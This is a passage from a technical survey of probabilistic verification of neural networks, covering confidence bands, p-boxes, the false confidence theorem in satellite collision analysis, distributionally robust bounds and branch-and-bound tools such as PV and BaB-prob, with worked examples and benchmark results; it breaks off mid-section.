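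The inequality dates from 1956, and Massart found the best constant in 1990 (Reeve, 2024, *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*). Reeve also proves versions whose margin shrinks where F is close to 0 or 1. These help with rare failures, because a uniform margin of 0.043 is too wide to be useful for a probability near 0.001.

Suppose the engineer records 1,000 values of a, and 130 of them exceed 1.5, the point above which y₂ exceeds 3 in the example network. The probability that y₂ exceeds 3 is then between 0.087 and 0.173, with 95% confidence. This bound holds only with that confidence, however rigorous the later calculations are.

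Ferson and colleagues warn that algorithms for p-boxes assume the box is certain to contain the distribution, and they considered the theory for statistical boxes unfinished. With a fixed number of inputs and sound later steps, however, the final interval can be wrong only if at least one band is wrong. Five bands at 99% confidence therefore support a final interval at 95%. With 1,000 readings per input, raising each band's confidence from 95% to 99% increases its margin from 0.043 to 0.051.

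Up to 4.3% of the probability may lie above the largest reading, and the band does not limit how far above. With few readings, this tail can dominate the result. Ferson and colleagues use an exact table to build a 95% band from 15 readings, which gives a margin of 0.338. About a third of the probability could then lie above every reading, and their upper bound on the mean rises linearly with the maximum the analyst assumes.

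The readings must also be independent. A thousand values logged within one second may all share the same drift, and would then carry far less information than a thousand independent readings.

### Moments and ranges

Calibration reports often state a mean and a variance without the data behind them. The previous section used Cantelli's inequality to turn such numbers into a probability bound. However, Ferson and colleagues remark that it is unusual to know the exact moments and nothing else. If the mean and variance are estimates from a small sample, Cantelli's inequality does not apply directly, and the bound must account for the estimates' uncertainty. For several inputs, the corresponding description is a mean for each input and a covariance matrix. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) mentions verification work on random perturbations described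 this way.

A mean can also be combined with a range. Suppose a lies in [−2, 2] and has mean 0, and let p be the probability that a is above 1.5. Values above 1.5 contribute at least 1.5p to the mean, and the remaining values contribute at least −2(1 − p). Since the mean is 0, 1.5p − 2(1 − p) ≤ 0, which gives p ≤ 4/7 ≈ 0.571.

The weakest description of the inputs is a set of possible values. Hardware can sometimes guarantee one. For example, a 12-bit converter cannot output a code above 4,095. A range taken from past data is less safe because the largest value seen may be well below the largest possible. Experts' ranges are often too narrow. Ferson and colleagues cite findings that when people give ranges with 98% confidence, the true value falls outside them 20 to 45% of the time.

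The event that y₂ exceeds 3 depends only on a, so it shows what each kind of knowledge is worth:

| What the engineer knows about a | Probability that y₂ exceeds 3 |
|---|---|
| Uniform on [−2, 2] | 0.125 |
| 1,000 readings, 130 of them above 1.5 | 0.087 to 0.173, with 95% confidence |
| Mean 0 and variance 4/3 | 0 to 0.372 |
| Limits −2 and 2, mean 0 | 0 to 0.571 |
| Limits −2 and 2 only | 0 to 1 |

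### Putting one distribution in place of ignorance

If a is a calibration offset, fixed when the sensor left the factory, then y₂ is the same on every reading. For example, it is always 3.6 if the offset is 1.8 and always 2 if the offset is 1. An engineer who has only the limits might assume a uniform distribution and report 0.125, but in this case that number is not the frequency of any event.

Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, show how this mistake can hide a danger. Operators who track two satellites estimate how far apart they will be at their closest approach. The usual method treats the true separation as a Gaussian centred on that estimate. The collision probability is then the Gaussian's mass on a disc of radius R, where R is the combined radius of the satellites. If the tracking error has standard deviation S in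 both directions, and the best estimate is a direct hit, this probability is

1 − e^(−R²/2S²).

The formula gives a collision probability of 39% for S = R and 0.5% for S = 10R, and the probability keeps falling as the data get worse. No other estimate gives a higher probability than a direct hit, so when S = 10R the operators will always compute at least a 99.5% chance that the satellites are safe, even when they are about to collide.

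Lowering the alarm threshold does not solve the problem. A NASA group treats any computed collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this rule flags 91.2% of impending head-on collisions when the tracking error S is 10 times the combined radius R, 64.8% at S = 20R, and none above S = 33.74R. For a combined radius of 5 metres, that last limit is a tracking error of about 170 metres, and errors of hundreds of metres are usual.

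The arithmetic is correct, and the same numbers would make sense if a faulty thruster had pushed one satellite in a random direction, because a larger spread would then make a collision less likely. Here the larger spread comes from poor tracking data, which make the operators' estimate less certain but do not affect the satellites' paths.

The false confidence theorem generalises this case. It applies to any method that turns data into a probability density for a fixed unknown quantity θ, provided the density has a finite maximum for almost all data. For any α and p strictly between 0 and 1, there is a false statement about θ to which the method assigns probability at least 1 − α in at least a share p of repeated data sets.

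1. Find a height η that the density stays below in at least a share p of the data sets.
2. Draw a neighbourhood of volume α/η around the true value.
3. In those data sets, the neighbourhood receives probability at most η · α/η = α.
4. The statement "θ is outside this neighbourhood" is false, but it receives probability at least 1 − α.

The neighbourhood may be so small that the false statement does not matter, and Balch and colleagues accept that this must be checked case by case. For satellites it does matter, because the neighbourhood is the collision itself. A Bayesian can reply that most badly tracked encounters end safely, so a low computed probability may be right on average. That defence requires the assumed distribution to match the real frequency of close encounters, and it does not help an operator who needs to detect the rare collision.

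Networks can have the same problem, because their failures may occupy small regions of the input space. Suppose a network fails only when a fixed offset lies between 1.5 and 2. If the offset is uniformly distributed on [−2, 2], the probability of failure is 1/8. If a less precise data sheet widens the limits to −10 and 10, the probability falls to 1/40, even though the engineer knows less about the offset.

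A Dempster-Shafer structure avoids this by leaving mass uncommitted. With a single focal element [−10, 10], failure and safe operation each have belief 0 and plausibility 1. For satellites, Balch and colleagues recommend manoeuvring whenever the uncertainty regions around the two estimated positions overlap. They size the regions to cap the rate of missed collisions.

### Wrong and shifting distributions

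Even a well-supported distribution can go out of date as sensors age or operating conditions change. A bound computed from a p-box still holds if the distribution changes but stays inside the box. An engineer who has verified the network for one distribution P can instead ask how far the true distribution Q may be from P before the guarantee becomes useless.

The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If it is at most e, replacing P with Q changes the probability of any output event by at most e, because that event has the same probability as the set of inputs that produce it. For example, if e is 0.01, an interval of 0.05 to 0.08 proved for P becomes 0.04 to 0.09 for Q. This works for every network and doesn't require running the verifier again.

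Such a bound suits a sensor that works as described except for occasional glitches. If glitches affect at most 1% of readings, then e is at most 0.01, whatever values the glitches produce. But if e is 0.001, a guarantee of at most one failure in a million weakens to about one in a thousand. Total variation also doesn't measure how far values move. Rounding a continuous reading to the nearest thousandth gives a distance of 1, the maximum, because the rounded values have probability zero under the original distribution. For the same reason, no finite set of readings can show that e is small without further assumptions.

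The Wasserstein distance between P and Q is the smallest average distance by which one must move probability to turn P into Q. A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ around P contains every distribution within distance ρ of P. If all readings drift by 0.01, the new distribution is at distance 0.01 from P, so ageing tests that measure drift can support a choice of ρ. Estimating the radius from data alone is hard when there are many inputs. With five inputs, halving the radius takes roughly 32 times as many readings.

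The worst distribution in the ball moves some inputs more than others. Let a be uniform on [−2, 2], so that y₂ reaches 3 with probability 0.125. A drift of 0.01 in every reading raises this probability to 0.1275. The worst distribution at distance 0.01 moves only the inputs between 1.217 and 1.5, raising them to the threshold of 1.5, and this increases the probability to 0.196.

For a larger network, nobody can usually find the worst distribution by hand, but a simple bound is available. Suppose the output y changes by at most K times the distance that the input moves. For any r above 0,

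Q(y ≥ t) ≤ P(y ≥ t − Kr) + ρ/r.

Each input under Q was moved from an input under P, by at most ρ on average. If y reaches t after the move, either the input moved by more than r, or y was already at least t − Kr before the move. By Markov's inequality, the first case has probability at most ρ/r. For y₂, K is 2. With ρ = 0.01 and r = 0.2, the bound is 0.175 + 0.05 = 0.225, somewhat above the exact 0.196. The second case involves only P and a tighter limit on the output, so any method that bounds probabilities under P can bound its probability.

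Distributionally robust verification means proving a guarantee for every distribution in a chosen set, called an ambiguity set. P-boxes, moment conditions and Wasserstein balls all define such sets. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) defines the verification problem as showing that a condition on the output holds for every input distribution in a given set. The stated reason is that the precise noise distribution is usually unknown. Dutta, Caprio and colleagues pursue the same aim with statistical methods in *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks*.

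*Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) uses conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. If a is uniform on [−2, 2], the worst 5% of y₂ values occur when a is between 1.8 and 2, and their average is 3.8. If this average stays below the limit for every distribution in the ambiguity set, the output exceeds the limit at most 5% of the time under any of them. This condition is stricter than a 5% bound on the failure probability because it also restricts how far the output can exceed the limit.

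## Splitting the input space and adding up probabilities

Verifying the single region a < 1 gave a bound of 0.25 on the probability that z, the output of the example unit, reaches 2, against a true value of 0.0625 for independent uniform errors. The bound is loose because it counts the whole strip where a is at least 1 as if z reached 2 there, although z stays below 2 on three quarters of it. To tighten the bound, the engineer can cut the strip into small boxes, prove for as many as possible either that z stays below 2 or that it reaches 2, and add up the probabilities of the boxes in each group. Branch and bound automates this. It needs one fully specified input distribution because it computes the probability of every box it decides.

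### The algorithm

ProbabilityBounds, the version by Boetius and colleagues, takes a network, an input distribution and a property written as g ≥ 0, where g depends on the network's output. For example, the property that z is at least 2 has g = z − 2. The algorithm keeps a lower bound ℓ and an upper bound u on the probability p of the property, along with a list of undecided boxes. At the start, ℓ = 0, u = 1, and the list contains one box, the whole input space. The algorithm then repeats four steps.

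1. Take the most probable boxes from the list, up to a fixed batch size.
2. Compute a lower and an upper limit for g on each box, with a range-bound method such as CROWN.
3. If the lower limit is at least 0, mark the box "satisfied" and add its probability to ℓ. If the upper limit is below 0, mark the box "violated" and subtract its probability from u.
4. Cut every other box in two along one input, and put both halves back on the list.

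The most probable boxes come first because deciding them narrows the interval most. The choice of input to cut also matters. The simplest rule is to cut the longest edge. Boetius and colleagues get better results by trying a cut along each input, computing rough limits for the two halves with interval arithmetic, and keeping the most promising cut.

A whole-number input, such as an age from 18 to 65, splits into 18 to 41 and 42 to 65, and a categorical input splits into one value and all the others. An unbounded input, such as a Gaussian error, is cut first at 0 and then at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in each direction. The outermost pieces usually stay undecided, but their probability soon becomes negligible. A Gaussian error is more than eight standard deviations from its mean with probability about 10⁻¹⁵.

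Tighter range bounds reduce the number of cuts needed. In the example network, the property y₂ ≤ 3 holds throughout the box with a in [1, 1.5] and b in [0, 0.5]. Interval arithmetic only places y₂ in [1.5, 3.5], so it leaves the box undecided. Both hidden neurons are active throughout the box, so CROWN needs no approximation and returns the exact range [2, 3], which proves the property without another cut.

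Some questions involve several probabilities. PV (Probabilistic Verification), the full tool of Boetius and colleagues, runs a copy of ProbabilityBounds for each and combines the results by interval arithmetic. For example, the hiring criterion requires the acceptance rate for disadvantaged applicants to be at least 0.8 times the rate for advantaged applicants. If the two rates lie in [0.38, 0.46] and [0.44, 0.52] respectively, their ratio could be anywhere from 0.73 to 1.05, so PV keeps refining the bounds. Once the rates lie in [0.41, 0.44] and [0.46, 0.50], the ratio is at least 0.82, which proves that the criterion holds.

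### Working through the example unit

Let a and b be independent and uniform again. A regular grid shows how the bounds behave. Divide the input rectangle into cells 1 wide and 0.5 high, which makes 16 cells with probability 1/16 each. On a cell whose lower left corner is (a₀, b₀), the sum a + b runs from a₀ + b₀ to a₀ + b₀ + 1.5. No cell lies entirely at or above 2, so ℓ = 0. Two cells contain sums on both sides of 2, so u = 2/16 = 0.125. Halving the sides repeatedly gives:

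| Cell size | Cells | Satisfied | Undecided | Bounds on the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by 0.5 | 16 | 0 | 2 | [0, 0.125] |
| 0.5 by 0.25 | 64 | 2 | 4 | [0.031, 0.094] |
| 0.25 by 0.125 | 256 | 12 | 8 | [0.047, 0.078] |

(Some cells touch the line a + b = 2 only at their upper right corner. The table counts them as violated, since a single point has probability zero. The strict test in step 3 would leave them undecided, and the first interval would be [0, 0.25].)

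With cells of width 1/n and height 1/(2n), the interval is

[(1 − 1/n)/16, (1 + 1/n)/16].

Halving the sides therefore halves the width of the interval. Interval arithmetic is exact for this unit, so the only undecided cells are those that the line a + b = 2 crosses. In a deeper network, loose range bounds also leave some cells on either side of the boundary undecided.

ProbabilityBounds needs much less computation than the grid because it cuts only undecided boxes. Its first cut, at a = 0, settles the left half of the rectangle, where the sum never exceeds 1. A cut at a = 1 settles the next quarter. A cut at b = 0 then leaves only the square with a from 1 to 2 and b from 0 to 1 undecided, and that square has probability 1/8. After three cuts and seven range computations, the interval is [0, 0.125], the same as the grid gives with 16 cells.

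The closer the limit is to the true probability, the more splitting is needed to prove it. The 64-cell grid is enough to show that z reaches 2 at most 10% of the time. The true value is 6.25%, and proving a limit of 6.3% by repeated halving requires a grid of 262,144 cells. ProbabilityBounds with longest-edge cuts proves the same limit with at most 769 range computations.

### Why the bounds hold and when they close

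Let S be the union of the satisfied boxes and V the union of the violated ones. Soundness takes three lines.

1. The range bounds are valid, so the property holds everywhere in S and fails everywhere in V.
2. The boxes overlap at most on faces of probability zero, so ℓ = P(S) ≤ p and P(V) ≤ 1 − p.
3. Hence ℓ ≤ p ≤ 1 − P(V) = u.

This argument holds after any number of rounds, so the engineer can stop whenever the interval is narrow enough. It assumes exact arithmetic, but a program adds up many rounded probabilities. Boetius and colleagues do not account for this rounding error, although they say their method could be extended to do so.

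Completeness needs more conditions. Some concern the three procedures inside the algorithm:

- The limits for g must close in on each other as a box shrinks, and must coincide on a single point. Boetius and colleagues prove this for CROWN, and it also holds for interval arithmetic.
- The cutting rule must eventually shrink every input's interval.
- The selection rule must eventually reach every undecided box that has positive probability.

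Always taking the most probable boxes meets the last requirement. Cutting the longest edge meets the one before it, but the faster cutting rule, based on trial cuts, does not. Replacing every k-th cut with a longest-edge cut restores the guarantee at a similar speed. The published experiments use the faster rule alone, so the completeness theorem does not cover them, although their intervals are still sound.

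The question must also avoid two borderline cases. The first is when the true probability equals the threshold. If the engineer asks whether z reaches 2 with probability at least 1/16, every interval from the formula above has 1/16 strictly inside it, so PV runs forever.

Second, g must equal 0 with probability zero. For example, if g(x) = x − x, interval arithmetic overestimates the range of g on every box of positive width, so it cannot be used to show that g is at least 0. Every box remains undecided, and the probability bounds stay at 0 and 1.

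Boetius and colleagues consider this second condition mild, because one can require g ≥ ε for a tiny positive ε instead. But with ReLU networks, that change can greatly alter the probability. In the example unit, the property "z is at most 0", written as −z ≥ 0, has probability 1/2, whereas −z ≥ ε has probability 0. Relaxing the property to "z is at most ε" would be safer here, since its probability is only slightly above 1/2. Neither change is necessary in this example, because interval arithmetic returns exactly 0 wherever the neuron is inactive.

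### Which distributions give exact box probabilities

If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product over all inputs of Fᵢ(uᵢ) − Fᵢ(lᵢ), where Fᵢ is the cumulative distribution function of input i and the box runs from lᵢ to uᵢ in that input. For an input that takes whole numbers or categories, the factor is instead the sum of the probabilities of its values in the box. Under a mixture of such distributions, the probability of the box is a weighted sum of these products. Box probabilities can also be computed for Bayesian networks built from these distributions.

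Suppose the supply voltage is low half the time and high half the time. When it is low, a is uniform on [−2, 0] and b on [−1, 0]. When it is high, a is uniform on [0, 2] and b on [0, 1]. Given the voltage, the two errors are independent. Each error alone is still uniform on its full interval, but the two are now positively correlated. The square with a from 1 to 2 and b from 0 to 1 has probability 1/2 · 1/2 · 1 = 1/4, twice its previous value. Every undecided or satisfied cell in the table lies in that square, so all the bounds double. The finest grid now gives [0.094, 0.156], and the true value is 0.125.

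The range bounds on the boxes are the same in both calculations because they do not depend on the distribution. An engineer who revises her distribution can therefore keep the list of decided boxes and recompute only their probabilities. The new interval is sound, though it may be wide if the new distribution puts more probability on the undecided boxes.

Correlated Gaussian inputs are harder, since the probability of a box has no closed formula. Boetius and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a linear layer in front of the network. For inputs with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the layer computes Ax + μ, where AAᵀ = Σ and x is a vector of independent standard Gaussians. The layer's output has the same distribution as the original inputs, so the algorithm can split the space of x, where the inputs are independent.

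For the correlated Gaussian errors considered earlier, with mean 0, variances 4/3 and 1/3, and correlation 0.5, one suitable layer is

a = 1.155x₁ and b = 0.289x₁ + 0.5x₂.

The sum a + b is then 1.443x₁ + 0.5x₂. The bounds approach 0.095, the probability given earlier that the sum reaches 2. A box in the space of x corresponds to a parallelogram in the space of a and b.

This works because every joint Gaussian is a linear function of independent Gaussians. For uniform errors with a known covariance, a linear layer would produce the right covariance, but the errors it produced would generally not be uniform. The engineer would then be verifying a different distribution.

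### Experiments with few inputs

Boetius and colleagues ran their tests on a desktop computer with a four-core Intel i7-4820K processor from 2013, 32 GB of memory and no graphics card. They compared PV with three older tools.

FairSquare, from 2017, also divides the input space into boxes, but it chooses them with a computationally intensive logic solver. Its benchmark tests whether three tiny networks, with two or three inputs and at most two hidden neurons, treat men and women fairly under two definitions. The inputs are either independent or follow one of two Bayesian networks. PV and FairSquare ran on the same desktop with a limit of 15 minutes per problem. On the problems that both solved, PV took a median of 4 seconds and a maximum of 17, while FairSquare took a median of 44 seconds and a maximum of 657. PV also solved four problems that FairSquare did not finish.

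SpaceScanner, from 2020, divides the input space into polytopes, regions with flat sides at any angle. It was tested on one of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks by varying two of the five inputs around fixed reference points, by up to 5% of each input's full range, and bounding the probability of each of the network's five possible advisories. Boetius and colleagues repeated this design with 25 reference points, which makes 125 problems. PV took 21 seconds on average, with a median of 6 and a maximum of 209. The published average for SpaceScanner is 33 minutes, on a server processor with up to 46 threads. The problems are not identical, because the original reference points were unavailable and new ones were drawn at random. Even so, PV was about 90 times faster on weaker hardware, which is hard to attribute to the choice of points.

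The third comparison lets all five ACAS Xu inputs vary uniformly over a large region and asks how often a network violates a safety property. ProVe_SLR, from 2023, computes this rate exactly by a parallel branch and bound, but gives no usable answer until it finishes. ProbabilityBounds gives an interval that narrows as it runs:

| Network | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 1 hour | Exact rate, with ProVe_SLR's time |
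|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43%, in 8 h 46 min |
| N4,9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15%, in 12 h 21 min |
| N5,8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20%, in 4 h 35 min |

The times for ProVe_SLR come from its own paper and were measured on a newer processor and a graphics card. For a tolerance of 5%, ten seconds of ProbabilityBounds is enough on all three networks. For a tolerance of 2%, one minute is enough only on N4,9, and even an hour is not quite enough on N5,8. The intervals also narrow slowly. On N4,3, running 60 times as long made the interval only 2.6 times narrower.

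Boetius and colleagues built a benchmark called MiniACSIncome from United States census data to find the limits of PV. Its networks predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year, and the task is to determine whether they favour one sex. The eight problems use between one and eight input variables, such as age, education and weekly working hours, and each has a network with ten hidden neurons. A Bayesian network fitted to the data supplies the input distribution.

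All the variables are discrete, so one could run the network on every combination of values. This is faster than PV for up to three variables, but four variables give 38,000 combinations and eight give 2.4 billion. PV solved each of the first seven problems in less than 30 minutes but did not solve the eighth within an hour.

Boetius and colleagues also tried larger networks on the four-variable problem, with up to 10,000 neurons in one layer or ten layers of ten neurons, and the running time hardly changed. This is weaker evidence that PV scales than it seems, because the larger networks predicted income no better than the small one. They may have learned an equally simple boundary between "yes" and "no", and that boundary largely determines how many boxes PV needs.

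### Splitting on hidden neurons

When a network has hundreds of inputs, splitting the range of one input barely changes the bounds on the output. Range verifiers for image networks therefore split on the sign of a hidden neuron's input instead, because ReLU is linear on either side of zero. Boetius and colleagues call this approach promising for probabilities too, but warn that the resulting regions are not boxes and that their probabilities take a lot of computation. Wang and Tsiotras built BaB-prob on this idea.

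A branch in BaB-prob is a list of sign conditions, such as "the first hidden neuron is active and the second is not". For each branch, the algorithm computes linear functions of the inputs that bound the output and the hidden neurons from below and above. It then computes two probabilities:

- a lower bound, the probability that the linear bounds guarantee both the property and all the sign conditions;
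- an upper bound, the probability that the linear bounds leave both possible.

Summing the lower and upper bounds separately over all branches gives lower and upper bounds on the probability that the property holds. If these do not settle the question, BaB-prob splits the branch with the largest gap between its two bounds.

The example unit has a single hidden neuron with input a + b. Before any split, the linear bounds are a + b ≤ z ≤ (a + b + 3)/2. The lower bound is at least 2 when a + b ≥ 2, which has probability 1/16, and the upper bound is at least 2 when a + b ≥ 1, which has probability 1/4. The first probability interval is therefore [0.0625, 0.25]. After one split on the neuron, z equals a + b in the active branch and 0 in the other. Only the active branch contributes, and it contributes exactly 1/16, so the interval shrinks to the single value 0.0625. Splitting the input into boxes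 can only approach this value, because a finite set of boxes cannot exactly fill the triangle where a + b ≥ 2.

Likewise, in any ReLU network, a branch's two bounds coincide once it has no unstable neurons left, so BaB-prob terminates after finitely many splits. This proves completeness without assuming that g equals 0 with probability zero. But the number of branches can double with each unstable neuron, and each branch requires computing the probability that the input lies in a polytope. For Gaussian inputs, this calculation is standard in principle but slow in many dimensions.

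Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimate each of these probabilities from 100,000 random samples. Their proof of soundness assumes exact probabilities, so it does not cover the certificates in their experiments, which are confidence bounds. They report a confidence above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the problems solved, and count the rest as successes too. Their confidence formula uses estimates in place of unknown variances and does not correct for checking the result repeatedly and stopping when it looks good enough, so the true confidence may be somewhat lower than reported.

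They tested two rules for choosing the neuron to split. The first always takes an unstable neuron from the earliest layer that has one. All earlier layers are then linear within the branch, so the split introduces no approximation. The second estimates which neuron's split would improve the output bounds most, and accepts that neuron only if the probability that the linear bounds fail to determine its sign is at most 0.01. The first rule did better on most fully connected networks, but the second needed fewer splits on convolutional image networks, sometimes by a factor of a hundred.

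The main experiments ask whether a property holds with probability at least 0.95 when Gaussian noise disturbs a given input. Each tool had 120 seconds per problem on a computer with an RTX 4090 graphics card. The percentages below are the shares of problems for which a tool gave an answer in time, on networks from the 2025 verification competition:

| Benchmark | Inputs | PV | Better version of BaB-prob |
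|---|---|---|---|
| linearizenn | 4 | 100% | 95.0% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92.5% | 48.4% |
| cersyve (control tasks) | 2 to 5 | 91.7% | 100% |
| safeNLP | 30 | 41.5% | 99.8% |
| relusplitter (digit images) | 784 | 18.8% | 100% |
| cora | 784 to 3,072 | 17.2% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 3,072 | 7.0% | 57.0% |

PV clearly performs best on ACAS Xu, and BaB-prob performs best on everything with 30 inputs or more. Wang and Tsiotras also trained 22 classifiers of digits and small photographs and tested 30 images on each. PV did not solve more problems on any classifier than PROVEN, a 2019 method that computes linear bounds once and never splits, so splitting the input space brought no visible benefit within two minutes.

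The comparison is somewhat unfair to PV, which is designed to process large batches of boxes in parallel but processed only four or eight at a time in nearly all these tests. BaB-prob also had the advantage of sampled probabilities. Neither point is likely to explain a gap as large as 19% versus 100%.

BaB-prob's success rate fell to 57% on digit classifiers with ten layers of 1,024 neurons, and to 33% on the largest convolutional network for photographs. The noise in these tests was small. For the digit images, 99.7% of it fell within 0.02 of the original image. BaB-prob needs a bounded input set, such as the ball of radius 0.02 around the image. Counting all noise outside the ball as failure lowers a guarantee of 0.95 to about 0.947.

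### Letting samples place the cuts

Li and colleagues also use boxes but choose the cuts differently. Halving a box ignores where the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs is. In the example unit, a single cut at a = 1 would settle three quarters of the probability, whereas ProbabilityBounds needs two cuts to settle as much.

Their algorithm finds such cuts by running the network on random inputs:

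1. Take the undecided box with the highest probability and draw sample inputs from it, partly from the input distribution and partly uniformly.
2. If both safe and unsafe outputs occur, discard most of the samples whose outputs are far from the safety limit, and draw new ones until enough lie close to it.
3. Fit a regression tree to the samples. This is a standard statistical model that divides a box into smaller boxes by successive cuts, placed so that the samples in each piece are as similar as possible.
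4. Bound the output on each piece with CROWN, and mark the piece safe, unsafe or undecided.

Li and colleagues call the resulting boxes probabilistic hulls. If the Gaussian inputs are correlated, the hulls line up with the distribution, which has the same effect as adding a linear layer. The samples affect only where the cuts go. An unlucky sample leads to poor cuts and a wide interval, but the interval is still valid because CROWN must still prove each hull safe or unsafe. In BaB-prob, by contrast, sampling error enters the final bounds.

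Li and colleagues tested the method on nine ACAS Xu networks, using an Intel Xeon processor and an RTX 4090. It took between 47 and 386 seconds to compute intervals for the probability of safe behaviour, which were between 0.015 and 0.076 wide. ProbStar, a 2023 tool that follows the linear pieces of a ReLU network, took 145 to 747 seconds without using the graphics card, and its intervals were between 0.046 and 0.120 wide. The new method gave the better lower bound on safety for all nine networks, but ProbStar gave the better upper bound for eight of them. ProbStar therefore proved more of the failures in those eight, which matters to anyone trying to show that a network is not safe enough.

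Plain branch and bound, which halves the longest edge each time, did not finish on any of the nine networks within two hours. The experiment did not test the faster cutting rule of Boetius and colleagues, so it does not show whether regression trees beat PV at its best. Li and colleagues also chose their settings by trying 250 combinations on one of the nine networks, and that network has the narrowest interval in the results.

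The method also handles other activation functions. Nine of the test networks imitate those of ACAS Xu but use the smooth tanh function, to which ProbStar does not apply. The method finished within 23 minutes on each of them and left gaps of at most 0.078. Plain branch and bound reached the 30-minute limit on seven, with gaps of up to 0.232.

The results on a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs are much weaker. For four combinations of network and property, the intervals were 0.65, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.08 wide. ProbStar did worse on all four, but an interval 0.65 wide is still little help to an engineer making a decision. The method took only 13 to 34 seconds on these problems because of its stopping rule. Li and colleagues prove that the total undecided probability eventually falls below any chosen threshold, but in the rocket experiments they stopped as soon as no single hull had a probability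 above 0.001. The gap of 0.65 therefore consists of at least 650 hulls, each too improbable to refine further under that rule. A longer run would narrow the interval, but the experiments do not show by how much.

Li and colleagues name two causes of slow progress besides the number of inputs. CROWN takes up most of the running time, and some hulls need many cuts before a piece is entirely safe or unsafe, even though they cross the safety boundary only at a small corner. Li and colleagues suggest shrinking such a hull until it no longer touches the boundary instead of cutting it, but have not yet tried this.

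## Carrying a distribution through the layers

Branch and bound produces an interval for the probability of one event. If the engineer changes the limit on her output from 2 to 2.5, some boxes that counted as satisfied no longer do, and she has to bound the probability again. Other methods carry a description of the whole distribution from layer to layer. Many can bound the output's cumulative distribution function F(t), the probability that the output is at most t, at many values of t in one run. Some also accept p-boxes, which give only lower and upper bounds on each input's cumulative distribution function.

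The second output of the example network is a convenient test case, because its true probability is easy to work out. It is

y₂ = max(0, a − b) + max(0, a + b),

with a between −2 and 2 and b between −1 and 1. This output is at least 2 exactly when a is at least 1:

- If a ≥ |b|, then y₂ = 2a, which is at least 2 exactly when a ≥ 1.
- If a < |b|, then a is below 1 and at most one hidden neuron is active, so y₂ is the larger of 0 and a + |b|. Since a + |b| is less than 2|b|, which is at most 2, y₂ stays below 2.

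When a is uniform, the event therefore has probability 1/4.

### Two linear functions around the network

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, showed that a range verifier such as CROWN already does most of the work. Write L and U for CROWN's lower and upper linear bounds on an output g, so that L ≤ g ≤ U throughout the verified region. If L exceeds t, then g does too, and if g exceeds t, then U does too. So if the input always lies in the region,

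P(L > t) ≤ P(g > t) ≤ P(U > t).

The probability in the middle is hard to compute, but the outer two concern only weighted sums of the inputs.

For y₂, the upper lines of the two ReLUs give y₂ ≤ a + 3, as before. Lower lines with slope 1 give y₂ ≥ (a − b) + (a + b) = 2a. The probability that y₂ reaches 2 therefore lies between P(2a ≥ 2) = 0.25 and P(a + 3 ≥ 2) = 0.75.

The lower limit happens to be exact. A slope of 0 gave the best lower limit on the range of y₂, but here it gives only y₂ ≥ 0, so the lower limit on the probability is 0. A verifier that tunes its slopes for range bounds may therefore produce poor probability bounds.

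With a few independent inputs, one can compute the distribution of a weighted sum directly. For many inputs, Weng and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose that each input varies independently and symmetrically within ε of its centre. Let L have weights Aᵢ and the value μ > 0 at the centre. Then

P(L > 0) ≥ 1 − exp(−μ² / (2ε² ΣAᵢ²)).

A proof that covers every input requires μ > ε Σ|Aᵢ|. With 784 weights of 1, that means μ > 784ε, but a probability of 99.99% requires a μ of only about 120ε. For a fixed linear function, the engineer could tolerate 6.5 times as much noise by accepting a failure probability of up to 0.01%.

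The gains on real networks were much smaller. Weng and colleagues tested classifiers of digits and small photographs, where g is the score of the predicted class minus the score of one rival class. With CROWN's bounds, the noise level they could certify rose by 79% on a network with two layers of 20 neurons, by 34% on one with four layers of 1,024, and by 11% on a seven-layer photograph classifier. Lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 5% barely helped, raising the certified level on the four-layer network from 0.01288 to 0.01295. The linear functions must bound g over the whole noise region, and the gap between them widens quickly as the region grows, so this gap limits the certified level far more than the required probability does.

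Two details affect how to read these figures. Weng and colleagues call the 99.99% a confidence, but they draw no samples, so in the terms used here it is a probability bound. It also covers one rival class at a time. With nine rivals, the failure probabilities could add up to 0.09%. (The description of the experiments confines the noise to the range already proved safe for every input, where the probability would be 1 anyway. The comparison makes sense only if the noise range grows with ε, as it does in the formula.)

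A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian inputs is itself Gaussian, even if the inputs are correlated, which simplifies the calculation for Gaussian noise. But L and U enclose the network only inside the region, and Gaussian noise can fall outside it. Weng and colleagues limit the standard deviation to a third of the distance to the region's edge, arguing that 99.7% of the noise then falls inside. That figure is correct for one input. With 784 independent inputs, the probability that all of them stay inside is only 0.12, as computed earlier. Their Gaussian formula, which they write with an "approximately equal" sign, is therefore not a proof for an image classifier.

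Characteristic functions are another way to handle weighted sums. The characteristic function of X is the average of e^(itX), viewed as a function of t. For independent inputs, the characteristic function of a sum is the product of the separate ones, so that of a + b is

(sin 2t / 2t) · (sin t / t).

The product of characteristic functions is exact. Recovering a probability from it requires integrating over all t, and numerical integration gives only an approximation unless the program also bounds the integration error. ReLU has no comparable product rule. Because neurons in the same layer share inputs, a deeper network also needs their joint characteristic function.

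### Cutting the network into linear pieces

PROVEN has no way to tighten its bounds. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) bounds F as tightly as one likes, given enough computation. The method requires the input density to be known, bounded, piecewise continuous, and zero outside some box, so Gaussian noise must be truncated first.

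For a ReLU network, the calculation can even be exact. The network divides the input box into polytopes, and it is linear on each of them. The example network has four, one for each combination of active neurons. With uniform errors, finding F(1) for y₂ takes only some areas:

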